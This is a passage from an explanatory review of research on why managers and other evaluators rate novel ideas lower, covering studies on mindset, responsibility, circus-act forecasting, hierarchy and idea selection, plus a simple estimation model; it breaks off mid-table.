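In the doctoral dissertation *Putting the 'I' in Creativity Assessments*, Dennis (2022) tested a related idea in four online experiments with 188, 546, 1,024 and 554 people who had managed others. In the first three, participants recalled problems they had solved either creatively or by weighing costs, benefits and risks, while a control group described their daily routines. Everyone then played a manager at a sports company and judged product ideas. Two trained coders had given the more novel idea, running glasses linked to a phone, the same usefulness score as the less novel one.

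Dennis expected managers who had been thinking about costs to give the novel idea less credit for its novelty, but they did not do so in any of the experiments. The recall task worked poorly in the first two experiments. The third is the most informative because the task had the intended effect on how participants saw themselves, and the sample gave an 89% chance of detecting a small effect.

These results count against the claim that an economic mindset is enough to lower ratings of novel ideas. They do not directly contradict the 2018 studies, because Dennis gave participants no information about social approval. Every participant also played a manager responsible for new products, so even the control group may have been in an economic mindset.

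Two other experiments varied responsibility and reached different conclusions. *Do you see what I see?* (2025), by researchers from Rotterdam and Aarhus, separated expertise from responsibility, which usually go together in firms. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), 139 people with varying expertise judged scholarly ideas, some of them new. Expertise helped people recognise and select novel ideas, while a decision-maker's role made them worse at both and reduced the benefit of expertise in selection. The school reports that decision-makers pay more attention to risks, and advises firms to have experts with little responsibility for the decision describe the ideas' novelty before anyone chooses.

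*How Decision-Making Roles and Time Pressure Shape the Success of Product Innovation*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), reports a less consistent pattern. NIM and two universities gave 400 innovation managers either high or low responsibility for selecting products. In the first round of selection, novelty mattered more to managers with high responsibility, provided they were not short of time. In the final choice, novelty seemed to matter less to everyone. Responsibility therefore doesn't always make people value novelty less, and its effect may depend on how much time they have and how close they are to a final choice.

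### How this view differs from hidden aversion

On both views, an evaluator's situation can lower the rating of an unchanged idea, and doubt plays an important part. The aversion view is that any feeling of uncertainty can bring out a dislike of creativity, which lowers the rating. The second view is that the evaluator's task or role raises doubts about the idea, and these are enough to lower the rating even without such a dislike.

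The password pill helps to separate a dislike of novelty from a dislike of doubt. It was equally novel whether it had raised 22% or 94% of its goal, but the experienced decision-makers marked it down only when support was weak. If they disliked novelty itself, they should have marked it down in both cases. They may instead have disliked doubt, because strong support reassures people that an idea has promise.

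The practical advice differs as well. In an interview in Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Blocking Corporate Creativity*, Mueller describes a "how/best mindset" and recommends thinking like a curious inventor rather than a decision-maker, which would change the question the evaluator asks. Melwani suggests making decision-makers more comfortable with uncertainty, which would make just as much sense on the aversion view.

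The second view might also explain some of the evidence for the first. The lottery and the essay in favour of a single solution could have put people in an economic mindset. The horror film could have made people want safety, as the owl may have. These explanations are guesses because the researchers did not measure mindset in those experiments.

Conversely, Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan suggest that thinking about "how" may bring out negative associations with creativity, which would make it another trigger for the hidden aversion. They did not use an IAT, so they did not test this. If people took one after the writing task, a shift towards practicality in the "how" group would support the aversion view. If that group's creativity ratings fell while its IAT scores stayed the same, thinking about "how" would be enough to explain the drop.

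## Do managers predict the success of novel ideas worse than peer creators?

The experiments on mindset and responsibility mostly measured how creative an idea seemed, but a firm usually needs to know whether the idea will succeed. Justin Berg, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford, therefore tested creative forecasting, or how well people predict the success of novel ideas.

Famous mistakes are weak evidence of how well managers predict success. Several film studios turned down *Star Wars*, but nobody keeps a list of the bad films those studios were right to reject.

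### Forecasting the success of circus acts

*Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) tested how well people predict the success of new circus acts. Performers create the acts and managers decide which ones go into a show, a division of labor also found in many firms. Berg worked with a former creative director of Cirque du Soleil and a veteran circus artist to collect more than 150 videos of acts from around the world.

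According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, the forecasters were 177 creators, 120 managers, 42 people who did both jobs, and 150 laypeople. Each watched 10 videos and predicted what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video, and go to see the performance.

Berg compared these forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 members of the public, about 100 per act. Each viewer watched one randomly chosen video and rated it from 1 to 7. Viewers could also share the video online and give the performers any part of a small cash bonus they had earned. "Success" in this study therefore means the response to an online video, which may differ from ticket sales.

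Creators predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers were no more accurate than laypeople, and people who worked as both creators and managers scored between those two groups. Henrich Greve, who edited the journal that published the study, writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* that laypeople beat managers on one measure of accuracy.

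Much of the creators' advantage came from the more novel acts. According to Lee (2016), an article from Stanford's business school, managers tended to undervalue acts that departed from conventional circus. Some of these acts flopped, but others were among the most successful in the study. Creators were better than managers at predicting which would succeed.

Adam Grant, who supervised Berg's doctorate, describes the managers as too negative (Grant (2017), in *Six Ways to be an 'Original'*). But they specifically marked novel acts down relative to conventional ones, rather than just being harsh in general. This is closer to a novelty penalty than most laboratory results, because the audience's reaction measures each act's quality independently of the judges.

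### Are managers worse, or are creators better?

Managers did about as well as laypeople with no experience of the circus, which complicates the usual summary of this study, that managers are bad at judging new ideas. Compared with laypeople, creators have an advantage that managers lack.

We would expect managers to do better than laypeople, because they know the industry and most of them used to be creators. Perhaps something about the job cancels out what they know. Berg suggests that the creator's role may promote good taste while the manager's role may undermine it.

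But circuses don't choose their managers at random. Performers who prefer conventional acts may be more likely to go into management, in which case they would have been worse forecasters before they were promoted. Managers may also be older, or no longer know what other performers are doing. The intermediate result for people with both jobs fits these explanations as well as Berg's, and it comes from only 42 people. A better test would follow the same performers before and after they became managers.

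Circus creators know a great deal about their field, and they predicted the audience's reactions better than laypeople did. The results therefore don't support, as a general rule, Berg's conclusion that people's forecasts of new ideas are likely to get worse, or at best stay the same, as they gain knowledge of their field. If knowledge does harm forecasts, it seems to do so only for people in some roles.

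Grant also suggests skewed incentives as an explanation. Backing a bad idea may damage a manager's career, while rejecting a good one will probably never be found out. This could well affect what managers do at work, but in Berg's study they were predicting an audience's reaction to a video, not choosing acts for a show. Incentives could explain their forecasts only if years of caution had become a habit, much like the lasting economic mindset that Mueller and colleagues proposed for experienced decision-makers.

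The circus is also an unusual industry. "The entire domain is about novelty," Berg says in bobmorris.biz's *How Incredibly Creative People Come Up With Breakthrough Ideas*, although audiences expect to see certain things. Undervaluing novelty may do more harm in the circus than in a business whose customers mostly want the same thing as last year.

### Creators overrate their own acts

The creators' advantage disappeared when they judged their own work. Grant reports that, in a set of ten videos, performers ranked their own an average of two places higher than the audience did. Berg told Abrahams (2021) in a podcast interview that managers predicted an act's success better than its creator did.

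This makes it harder to attribute the results to creators' better taste alone. They had the same taste when they watched their own videos, but they also had a stake in the act and had spent a long time with it. The study therefore supports asking other creators about an idea, but it doesn't support letting the inventor decide.

Berg also found that creators lost some of their advantage over managers if their own poor ideas had succeeded in the market. They may have learned the wrong lesson from that success. For example, a performer whose mediocre act ran for years because it was in a popular show may conclude that audiences love that sort of act.

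Greve describes the finding more broadly, saying that creators with a strong record of success were especially bad at assessing acts, probably because they were overconfident. If any success makes people overconfident, a firm should be wary of asking its most successful designers. But if only undeserved success does, successful designers whose products were actually good may still be the best people to ask.

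### Does coming up with ideas make people better judges?

Berg attributes the difference between creators and managers to the kinds of thinking their jobs require. Creators first produce many possibilities (divergent thinking) and then narrow them down (convergent thinking). Managers see an idea only after someone else has produced it, so they go straight to convergent thinking and compare the idea with what has worked before.

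Suppose a manager at a bicycle company knows that every successful product for keeping saddles dry has been a cover. The hinged saddle looks nothing like a cover, so the manager expects it to fail. A designer who has spent the morning on the same problem may have noticed that people lose covers or forget to put them on. That gives the designer a reason to think the hinge could succeed, which the manager couldn't learn from past sales.

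Grant illustrates the danger of relying on the past with the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Executives at the television network NBC rejected it because, unlike their earlier hits, it lacked a sensible plot and characters to root for. The executive who backed it worked on variety shows and specials, and just found it funny. But this executive wasn't a comedy writer, so the story is about having less experience of sitcoms and doesn't show that coming up with ideas improves judgement.

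Berg tested that claim in a laboratory experiment by randomly assigning people to one of two tasks. The "creators" came up with ideas for new products, and the "managers" described criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas by their expected success with consumers. Berg had already established the correct order by testing the products on consumers.

Participants who had come up with ideas were significantly more likely to rank the best product first. Random assignment rules out greater talent or the choice of a creative career as the explanation. Nobody's job was at stake, so the difference didn't depend on a manager's incentives either.

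In the same talk, Grant says that five minutes of brainstorming made managers as good as peers at judging new ideas. He is probably referring to the laboratory experiment, in which the "managers" were participants given a manager's task, so we shouldn't assume that five minutes would undo the effect of twenty years in the job. Grant also recommends brainstorming about something unrelated, so that people don't get attached to their own ideas. But Berg's participants came up with product ideas before judging other product ideas, and this seems to have helped them.

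The two tasks may have had different effects because coming up with ideas improves forecasts, as Berg proposes, or because writing criteria makes them worse. For example, someone who has just written "must be easy to explain" may rank an unfamiliar product lower because it is hard to explain. The first explanation would be a reason to add a brainstorming session, and the second a reason to drop the checklist. A group that did an unrelated task before ranking the products would help to distinguish between them.

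### Better judgement, or just a liking for novelty?

The best of the four products was also highly novel, so anyone who simply liked novelty would tend to put it first and appear to be a good forecaster. Coming up with ideas might have made people better at recognising promising products, or just keener on unusual ones.

To tell these apart, we would need a second set of products in which the highly novel one is the worst. The table shows how the results might look. The percentages are invented, and each is the share of people who rank the novel product first.

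| Group | When the novel product is the best | When it is the worst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote criteria | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Generated ideas and now like novelty more | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Generated ideas and now judge better | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

Berg's experiment corresponds to the first column of percentages, in which the last two groups look identical. They differ in the second column because people who merely like novelty more would also favor the bad novel product more often. The gap between their two percentages would therefore be no larger than the gap for the people who wrote criteria.

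The circus study included both novel acts that flopped and novel acts that were hits. If creators had simply liked everything unusual, they would have overrated the flops, which would have lowered their accuracy. They were still more accurate than managers overall, which is some evidence that they were doing more than favouring novelty.

However, a general liking for novelty can improve forecasts if people start out too sceptical of it. If managers rated every novel act 20 points too low, adding 20 points to each would make their forecasts more accurate without making them better at telling a novel hit from a novel flop. The circus result could partly reflect this kind of correction. It would therefore be most informative to compare how accurately creators and managers ranked the novel acts alone.

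If brainstorming only makes people keener on novelty, it will help firms that reject too many unusual ideas and harm firms that already fund too many of them.

### Choosing among one's own early ideas

In a later set of five experiments, Berg found that people often chose poorly among ideas they had just had, which suggests that coming up with ideas doesn't make people better judges in general. Walsh (2019) describes the experiments in *Why your best idea may be your second favorite*. Participants came up with three rough ideas for something like a new piece of fitness equipment or a way to stop people falling asleep in self-driving cars, ranked them by promise, and then developed one. Separate groups of experts and consumers rated the creativity of the finished ideas.

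Participants ranked their ideas accurately when they had little time to develop one, but when they had more time, the ideas they had ranked second tended to end up the most creative. Each participant finished only one idea, so this pattern across people doesn't mean that everyone's second choice was their best.

Pride alone cannot explain this. These participants were ranking their own three ideas against one another, whereas performers who overrate their own acts are comparing them with other people's. If the participants had overrated all three ideas equally, they would still have ranked them correctly.

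Berg's explanation is that people give concrete ideas too much credit. Independent judges found the second-ranked ideas more abstract than the first-ranked ones. Most of a concrete idea's value is already apparent, so an abstract idea may have more room to improve. Asking participants "Why is this a good idea?" instead of "How is this a good idea?" helped them identify the most promising idea. This fits the construal-level argument that thinking about "how" makes people judge creative ideas less favorably.

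Participants in these experiments had only three or four ideas to choose from. Berg expects that if someone had ten or twenty, the most promising one would be in the top half of their ranking, but below their favourite. The experiments also measured how creative other people judged the finished idea to be, not how well it would sell. They therefore don't contradict the circus study, but they suggest that coming up with ideas is not enough to make someone a good judge of them.

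### When creators and outsiders disagree

Audience figures reveal a performer's overconfidence, but most firms have to choose between ideas before such figures exist. If a creator thinks an idea is excellent and an outsider thinks it is odd, either could be right.

Mark Kilgour, Scott Koslow and Huw O'Connor studied this kind of disagreement in advertising. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Why Do Great Creative Ideas Get Rejected?* (2020) reports that 49 creative professionals and 65 account executives took part, and that both groups came up with ideas. According to Brandcom's *Why Do Creative Ideas Get Rejected?* (2020), participants wrote down ideas for an insecticide campaign, chose the best one, developed it, and rated it for originality and for how well it suited the brand's strategy. Four graduate students who fitted the insecticide's target market then rated the same ideas. Managers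 were not the judges, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence about them.

The students and the creative professionals agreed more about originality than about strategic fit, which the professionals tended to rate higher. The more original the professionals thought an idea was, the less appropriate it seemed to the students. The students noticed the ideas' originality but doubted whether the ideas would serve their purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people fail to recognise creative ideas because they don't notice what is new about them.

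Kilgour and colleagues suggest that the professionals made a leap of reasoning that the students couldn't see. On this account, a campaign may look bizarre because nobody has explained its strategy. They recommend first picking out the most original ideas, including outrageous ones, and then identifying the strategy behind each.

But the professionals may have been overconfident, like the circus performers. No campaign ran and nobody counted sales, so we can't tell from the study who was right. There is some reason to side with the students, because they resembled the advertisement's audience, who wouldn't get an explanation of the strategy either.

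### When hierarchy improves selection

If people overrate their own ideas, supervision might help them choose better. *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection* (Keum and See, 2017) tested this by asking 101 adults, who had worked for an average of 23 years, to imagine being a junior manager. Some believed that a vice president would monitor and assess their work, while others believed that a team of equals would. Everyone listed ideas for protecting the environment and then picked the best five from a list of their own ideas and 20 that supposedly came from co-workers.

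People under a vice president came up with slightly fewer ideas than people in a team of equals (6.7 against 7.8), but they favoured their own less. Co-workers' ideas made up about three-quarters of the list, so people choosing at random would have picked them about three-quarters of the time. People under a vice president picked them 63% of the time, and people in a team of equals did so only 51% of the time.

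Two independent raters also judged the supervised group's picks to be more original, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Keum and See used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. By the more usual two-tailed standard, this difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction in favouring one's own ideas is statistically significant on either test.

The results show that people select somewhat more fairly when they expect a superior to assess them. They don't show that managers are good at selecting ideas, because the vice president in this experiment never chose any. The finding is compatible with Berg's results, since the circus managers judged creators' acts better than the creators themselves did.

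Keum and See also examined sales at a fashion retailer with 16 brands. Thirteen of its designers rated how hierarchical each brand's design team was. The researchers then measured the share of each design's production run that sold, adjusting for price, discounts and other factors. They separated basic clothes, most of which repeat an earlier season's design with small changes, from trendy ones, which are mostly new. They also separated designs planned many months ahead from those added after the season started.

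| Type of design | Main task, according to Keum and See | Change in share sold per extra point of hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, planned ahead | choosing among past designs | +3.1 percentage points |
| Trendy, planned ahead | inventing new designs | −0.9 |
| Basic, added in season | restocking | −0.9 |
| Trendy, added in season | choosing among visible trends | +9.7 |

Hierarchical teams did better where the main task was to choose, but in both cases they had a good deal of evidence about what customers wanted, because they were choosing among designs with a sales record or trends that had already appeared in the shops. Berg's managers had to judge new acts without such evidence. Hierarchy may therefore help people select familiar things but not novel ones.

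Hierarchy was associated with slightly lower sales for new designs planned months ahead, the closest match to the circus acts. Each extra point of hierarchy reduced the odds of a hit, meaning a design that sold more than 85% of its run, by about a third. It also reduced the odds of a miss (less than 50%), but only by about 13%. Keum and See attribute the lost hits to designers censoring themselves, and argue that selection matters little here because teams put most of their new designs into production. But the sales figures would look much the same if chief designers turned down some of the bolder designs.

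The retailer's data cannot settle this because they include only the clothes the retailer made. In Berg's study, the public also saw the acts that managers expected to fail. The retailer's data also cover only 16 brands, which may differ in many ways besides hierarchy.

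## Third view: novel ideas can be marked down without any aversion

On the third view, ordinary judgements can account for the low ratings, without anyone disliking novelty or having a manager's responsibilities. A shop owner who can stock only one product may choose the waterproof cover over the hinged saddle because the cover is easier to make. The owner may also not notice how new the hinge is, or may notice and not know whether it will last.

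### Picking the "best" idea

People who mostly want ideas that work will pass over original ones whenever the two qualities seem to conflict. Rietzschel's doctoral thesis, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), tested how well people choose among ideas after a brainstorm. Rietzschel and two of the thesis supervisors, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, returned to the subject in papers published in 2010 and 2014.

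In one experiment, 55 psychology students spent 15 minutes listing ways to improve their department's teaching and then picked their best idea. The ideas they picked were no more original or feasible than their average idea, so on these measures they did no better than chance. Some students first crossed out their weak ideas, which left 10 on their shortlist, compared with about 6 for students who marked their strong ones, but they chose no better. Telling students that a good idea is both original and feasible didn't improve their choices either. It led them to give more weight to originality, but they gave feasibility the same weight with or without the instruction.

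Rietzschel then gave 85 students the same list of 50 ideas about teaching. Half had to choose the four "best" ideas and half the four "most creative". Trained raters had scored every idea from 1 to 5.

| Ideas | Average originality | Average feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| Chosen as "best" | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| Chosen as "most creative" | 2.78 | 2.79 |

Changing the instruction made a large difference to the originality of the ideas students chose (*d* of about 1.4). The students could evidently tell which ideas were original, and their average ratings ranked the 50 ideas in much the same order as the trained raters' did. They chose unoriginal ideas as the "best" because they were looking for qualities other than originality.

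Students choosing the "best" ideas gave up some originality for almost no extra feasibility, so feasibility alone does not explain their choices. They said they had tried hardest to choose ideas they would like to see carried out (4.64 out of 5), followed by feasible ideas (3.82) and original ones (2.25). They were judging proposals for their own courses. A student who wants shorter queues at the library has good reason to choose an unoriginal idea that would shorten them.

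Students who chose the "most creative" ideas were less satisfied with the quality of their choices (3.76 against 4.27). They had been told to choose by a standard that wasn't their own, which would leave people less satisfied whatever they thought of novelty. The lower satisfaction therefore doesn't show that they disliked original ideas, though a supporter of the aversion account could read it that way.

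In a further experiment, 102 students chose from their own ideas. Those who had to keep originality in mind chose ideas that were more original than their own average (2.64 against 2.31) and no less feasible. Those who had to keep their experience as students in mind chose ideas of about average originality.

Rietzschel calls the overall pattern a bias against originality, but concedes that it might be described just as well as "a bias in favor of feasibility" combined with a belief that feasible ideas cannot be original. That belief has some basis, since in the experiment with 102 students, those whose ideas were more original on average also tended to have less feasible ones (a correlation of −0.57). But the students who chose ideas for originality picked ones that were no less feasible, so people who assume a strict trade-off will miss some good options.

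Feasibility matters more to people who have to carry out the idea. In the experiment with the toy elephant, researchers asked 403 children to select the most original ideas for making the toy more fun. Some of the children knew that they would then have to build one of their choices, and they chose feasible ideas over original ones. It would be odd to call this an aversion to creativity, since children who have to build the idea have an obvious reason to choose something easy to make.

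However, a preference for feasible ideas explains choices better than it explains creativity ratings. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, note that novelty seemed to count for more than usefulness when people evaluated creativity in a handful of recent studies. Someone who doubts that the hinged saddle is practical can still rate it as highly inventive. Yet uncertain participants in the 2012 experiments gave the running shoe lower scores on words such as "novel" and "inventive", which a preference for feasible ideas doesn't explain.

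### Choosing what to fund

Students might ignore originality simply because nobody asked for it. In *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, Blair and Mumford (2007) made novelty part of the goal by asking 165 students to act for an invented charitable foundation that wanted to expand in "new and useful" directions. The students chose the better project idea in each of 72 pairs.

Four doctoral students had rated the ideas, which came from other students, on 12 attributes. Every idea in the pairs was rated above average for usefulness. An original idea was paired with one that was low in originality but strong in some other way. The table shows how often the students chose ideas with various attributes. The rate across all the attributes was 48%.

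| Attribute of the idea | Share of times chosen |
|---|---|
| Fits social norms | 57% |
| Brings the desired results quickly | 55% |
| Complex to implement | 54% |
| Easy to understand | 53% |
| Benefits many people | 52% |
| Risky | 41% |
| Original | 40% |
| Fully described | 33% |

The students tended to reject original ideas, even though those ideas were useful and the foundation wanted something new. But a simple preference for feasibility doesn't explain the rest of the table, because ideas that were complex to implement did well. Blair and Mumford suggest that the students could use an idea's complexity to justify spending the money.

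The results don't fit a simple dislike of uncertainty either. A full description should leave less doubt about what a project involves, yet fully described ideas did worst. Blair and Mumford suggest that these ideas seemed too obvious to deserve a grant. The students seem to have been judging what a foundation ought to fund, with originality only one consideration among many.

After the pairs, the students recommended ideas for funding. Half could recommend only five, and half as many as they liked. In both groups, original ideas were about a fifth less likely than average to be recommended. Students with the limit recommended 2.7% of the original ideas, against an average of 3.3% across the attributes. Those without it recommended 7.4%, against an average of 9.2%. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that original ideas did better when the criteria were less strict.

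Time pressure seems to have mattered more. Students with no time limit recommended 5.4% of the original ideas, well below their average of 7.8% for all the attributes. Judging by the reported averages, students with a 20-minute limit recommended about 4.8% of the original ideas, which was also their average for all the attributes. Blair and Mumford conclude that people deliberately screen out original ideas, which get through only when the screening breaks down.

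This is weak evidence against an automatic dislike of novelty, which we would expect to affect hurried people at least as much as people with time to think. It is weak because the time limit didn't help original ideas in the 72 pairs, where students chose them 40% of the time with a limit and 41% without one.

### Failing to notice that an idea is original

So far the students seem to have known which ideas were original. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) argue in *Idea evaluation* that people also underestimate originality itself, a tendency they call a "so what" bias. If the owner of a bicycle shop thinks the hinged saddle is just another saddle, they will give it a low creativity rating without disliking anything about it.

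In the experiment, 181 students played a manager at an advertising agency. Each student read the emails of six teams, three planning a campaign for a chain of health clubs and three for spring-break holidays. For each client, one team had an idea of low originality, one of medium and one of high. The students rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with their intended scores of 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5.

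Students' ratings were off by an average of 1.23 points for the highly original ideas, 0.83 for the medium ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. They tended to rate the highly original ideas too low. The limits of the scale explain part of this, since a student can overrate an idea worth 4.5 by only half a point but can underrate it by 3.5. But the unoriginal ideas had the same problem in reverse, and the errors for them were smaller.

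Licuanan and colleagues also tested ways of reducing the error:

- *Writing about originality.* Some students wrote a short report on the strengths and weaknesses of each idea's originality before rating it. When the emails were simple, their average error for highly original ideas fell to 0.91, compared with 1.29 in the other conditions.
- *Learning how creative teams work.* Students who took a course on this beforehand had an average error of 1.12. Students who had no course and wrote no report had an average error of 1.28.
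- *Writing about performance.* A report on the team's overall performance made things worse if the student had taken no course and the emails involved more people and irrelevant office news. The average error was then 1.70.

The students seem to have underrated originality most when they had a lot to read and were looking for something else. An organisation could easily fix this by asking evaluators to write down what is new about an idea before they judge it.

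It is less clear that the students were wrong. The paper reprints the emails behind one of the "highly original" campaigns, in which the team offers members a discount for bringing a friend, as well as points towards vouchers for the club's shop. One member of the team mentions getting two free months at another club for bringing a sister. Three psychologists gave the highly original ideas an average of 4.7 out of 5, but a student who gave this one a 3 may have judged it more accurately.

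The result can be consistent with Rietzschel's finding that students and trained raters agreed about which ideas were more original than others. Students can rank ideas correctly and still score the most original ones too low.

### Novel ideas divide their judges

A judge may recognise that an idea is original without knowing what it is worth. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot examined this problem in five studies published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2024. They propose that people judge an idea by comparing it with something they already know. Most people compare a new waterproof cover with other covers, so they reach similar conclusions. With the hinged saddle, one person may think of a folding chair, another of a car's sunroof and a third of a gadget that broke last year, so they disagree about its value.

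The largest of the studies used pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. According to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*, the researchers collected 1,088 pitches from 12 seasons. Erman reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that 1,927 people online rated the pitches' novelty, and another 1,000 rated the value of the 250 most novel and 250 least novel. The second group disagreed more about the value of the most novel pitches than about that of the least novel.

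Johnson and Proudfoot found the same pattern in 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival between 2015 and 2022. The evaluators were people in the industry, connoisseurs and trained critics, so experts disagree about novel work too. Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024) lists two further studies, which used abstract art and unusual sandwiches.

According to Contagious, the remaining study, people were less willing to invest in an idea when others disagreed about its usefulness. They took the disagreement as a sign of risk. Novel ideas attract more disagreement, so they lose support even from investors who have nothing against novelty.

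Johnson had seen this as an army officer in Afghanistan in 2010, after helping to develop a new way of finding roadside bombs, in which soldiers would leave their armoured vehicles and search the road by eye. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, while others said Johnson wouldn't survive two weeks. Johnson thinks the sceptics were relying on their experience in Iraq, where the bombs contained more metal and the army's detection equipment worked better. Their doubts were therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in Afghanistan.

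Disagreement among judges can also keep novel ideas from going ahead, even if no one treats it as a sign of risk. Suppose an idea goes ahead only if three judges each give it at least 4 out of 7. A familiar idea and a novel one have the same average score of 5 across all possible judges, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the familiar idea and 1.5 for the novel one. If scores are normally distributed and the judges score independently, the familiar idea goes ahead about 93% of the time and the novel one about 42%. The committee appears biased against novelty, although its members like the two ideas equally on average.

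The effect reverses when the standard is very high. If all three judges have to give a score of at least 6, the novel idea goes ahead about 1.6% of the time and the familiar one almost never does. Disagreement can therefore help an idea, and in one experiment biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects that reviewers had disagreed about.

These findings help separate ordinary judgement from aversion. If everyone disliked novelty equally, novel pitches would get lower ratings, but people would agree about them as much as about other pitches. Instead, people disagreed more about the novel ones. This could be because some people are averse to novelty and others are drawn to it, but a simpler explanation is that people compared the pitches with different things.

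### How a cautious judge makes an estimate

Blair and Mumford argue that people discount original ideas partly because it is hard to be confident about how such ideas will turn out. A simple model shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a judge wants to estimate how good an idea is on a scale from 1 to 7. The judge has an impression of the idea, but knows that impressions can be wrong, and also knows how good ideas of this kind usually are. A cautious estimate combines the two:

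$$\text{estimate} = m + k(s - m)$$

Here *m* is the quality of the average idea, *s* is the judge's impression of this idea's quality, and *k* is the reliability of that impression, from 0 to 1. The judge trusts the impression completely if *k* is 1, and ignores it and assumes the idea is average if *k* is 0.

The value of *k* depends on how much ideas really differ in quality and how large the judge's errors are:

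$$k = \frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of the judge's errors}}$$

If the true quality of ideas has a standard deviation of 1 point, a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 should use a *k* of 0.8, and one whose errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2 should use a *k* of 0.4. When quality and errors both follow bell curves, no other estimate from the same information has a smaller average squared error.

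Suppose the average idea is a 4, and the waterproof cover and the hinged saddle both strike the judge as a 6. The judge has seen many covers and can trust this impression, so *k* is 0.8 and the estimate is 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6. The judge has never seen a hinged saddle, so *k* is 0.4 and the estimate is 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.8. The saddle gets a lower rating than the cover despite making an equally good impression. It would even rate below a cover that struck the judge as only a 5.5, for which the estimate is 5.2.

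If both products instead strike the judge as a 2, the estimate is 2.4 for the cover and 3.2 for the saddle. Novelty helps the saddle this time, because the judge is less sure that it is as bad as it looks.

### Telling caution from aversion

An averse judge would mark the saddle down in both cases. Suppose this judge trusts impressions of both products equally (*k* of 0.8) but takes 0.8 points off anything novel.

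| Impression | Familiar idea | Novel idea, cautious judge | Novel idea, averse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (good) | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 (poor) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The two judges give the good novel idea the same rating, but their ratings of the poor one differ by 1.6 points. Researchers therefore need to include poor novel ideas to distinguish caution from aversion.

The main experiments on aversion did not test poor novel ideas. The running shoe had done well in its pretest, so a cautious judge and an averse judge would both have marked it down. Blair and Mumford included only ideas with above-average ratings for usefulness. Berg's circus acts would be more informative because some of the novel acts were flops. If managers were cautious, they should have overrated those flops and underrated the hits.

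One construal-level experiment comes closer to the test. When students thought about "how" instead of "why", they rated the two creative ideas for student life lower and the other two slightly higher. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated ideas shrank from 2.59 points to 1.78. We would expect this if "how" thinking made students trust their impressions less, because a lower *k* moves every rating towards the average. However, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The test also needs an idea that is both novel and bad, and the low-rated ideas, such as a vegan campus, were fairly ordinary.

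The model also allows another reading of the results on originality. Licuanan and colleagues considered whether people expect most ideas to be unoriginal and adjust too little when they meet an exception. They thought this less likely because writing a report reduced the error, whereas such expectations are usually slow to change. But a cautious judge can reduce the error without changing the expectation. Looking closely at what is original about an idea makes the judge's impression more reliable, which raises *k* and allows a more extreme rating.

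Knowledge of the field should have a similar effect, and *Do you see what I see?* supports this. Expertise helped people select novel ideas both in its experiment with scholarly ideas and in its 11-month study of an international firm's ideas platform. Being in a decision-maker's role had the opposite effect in both studies. Caution alone doesn't explain that, because having the final say doesn't make someone's impression less reliable.

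The test is complicated by the possibility that most novel ideas are worse than most familiar ones, since familiar products have already survived some competition. A judge who believes this should use a lower *m* for novel ideas. If the average novel idea is a 2 and *k* is 0.4, an impression of 6 becomes an estimate of 3.6 and an impression of 2 stays at 2.0. Both estimates are lower than those for a familiar idea (5.6 and 2.4), as they would be if the judge were averse to novelty, but this judge may just know how often new products fail.

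Researchers could deal with this by telling participants that the novel and familiar ideas in the experiment are equally good on average, and rewarding accurate estimates. A cautious judge who believed them would then use the same *m* for both. If participants still marked down the poor novel ideas, aversion would explain this better than caution.

Caution explains the 2012 lottery experiment least well. A chance of winning extra money doesn't give people a reason to trust their impression of a running shoe less. Feeling uncertain about one thing might make people less confident in their judgement generally, which would lower *k*, but the lottery changed participants' IAT scores even though they had no ideas to judge.

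## Does uncertainty cause the penalty through an implicit attitude?

The lottery experiment is the best evidence for a hidden aversion to creativity, but the aversion view requires three causal steps. The lottery, essay or film has to make people uncertain, the uncertainty has to worsen their implicit attitude to creativity, and the worse attitude has to lower their ratings of creative ideas.

### Did the experiments change only uncertainty?

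The lottery offered people a possible gain as well as uncertainty, and thinking about money might make people favour practical things whether or not the payment is in doubt. Mueller and colleagues' essay experiment is some evidence against this, because it involved no money and still shifted IAT scores in the same direction. Researchers could also separate the effect of money from that of uncertainty by paying one group $5 for certain and giving the other a 50% chance of $10, which is worth the same on average.

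The essays have a different weakness. A student who has just argued that every problem has one correct solution may be less impressed by unusual answers without feeling anxious. Students who argued for one solution did feel more uncertain about an idea (4.36 against 3.87 out of 7, a *d* of about 0.38), but the essays' effect on ratings was almost twice as large (0.70). If the essays lowered ratings only by making students feel uncertain, the effect on ratings should be the smaller of the two, because other things also influence ratings. The essays therefore probably lowered ratings in some other way as well.

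In the fear study, Lee and colleagues had no neutral group, so the horror film may have lowered ratings or the other two clips may have raised them. The best reply is that anger and happiness produced nearly the same scores, which would be a coincidence if two such different emotions had raised ratings for different reasons. But nobody checked whether the clips changed people's feelings of certainty, and even pretest viewers reported only how fearful, angry and happy they were.

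The essay experiment is therefore the only one of the three in which researchers measured uncertainty and implicit bias in the same people. The correlations are not what the aversion view predicts:

| Link in the chain | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
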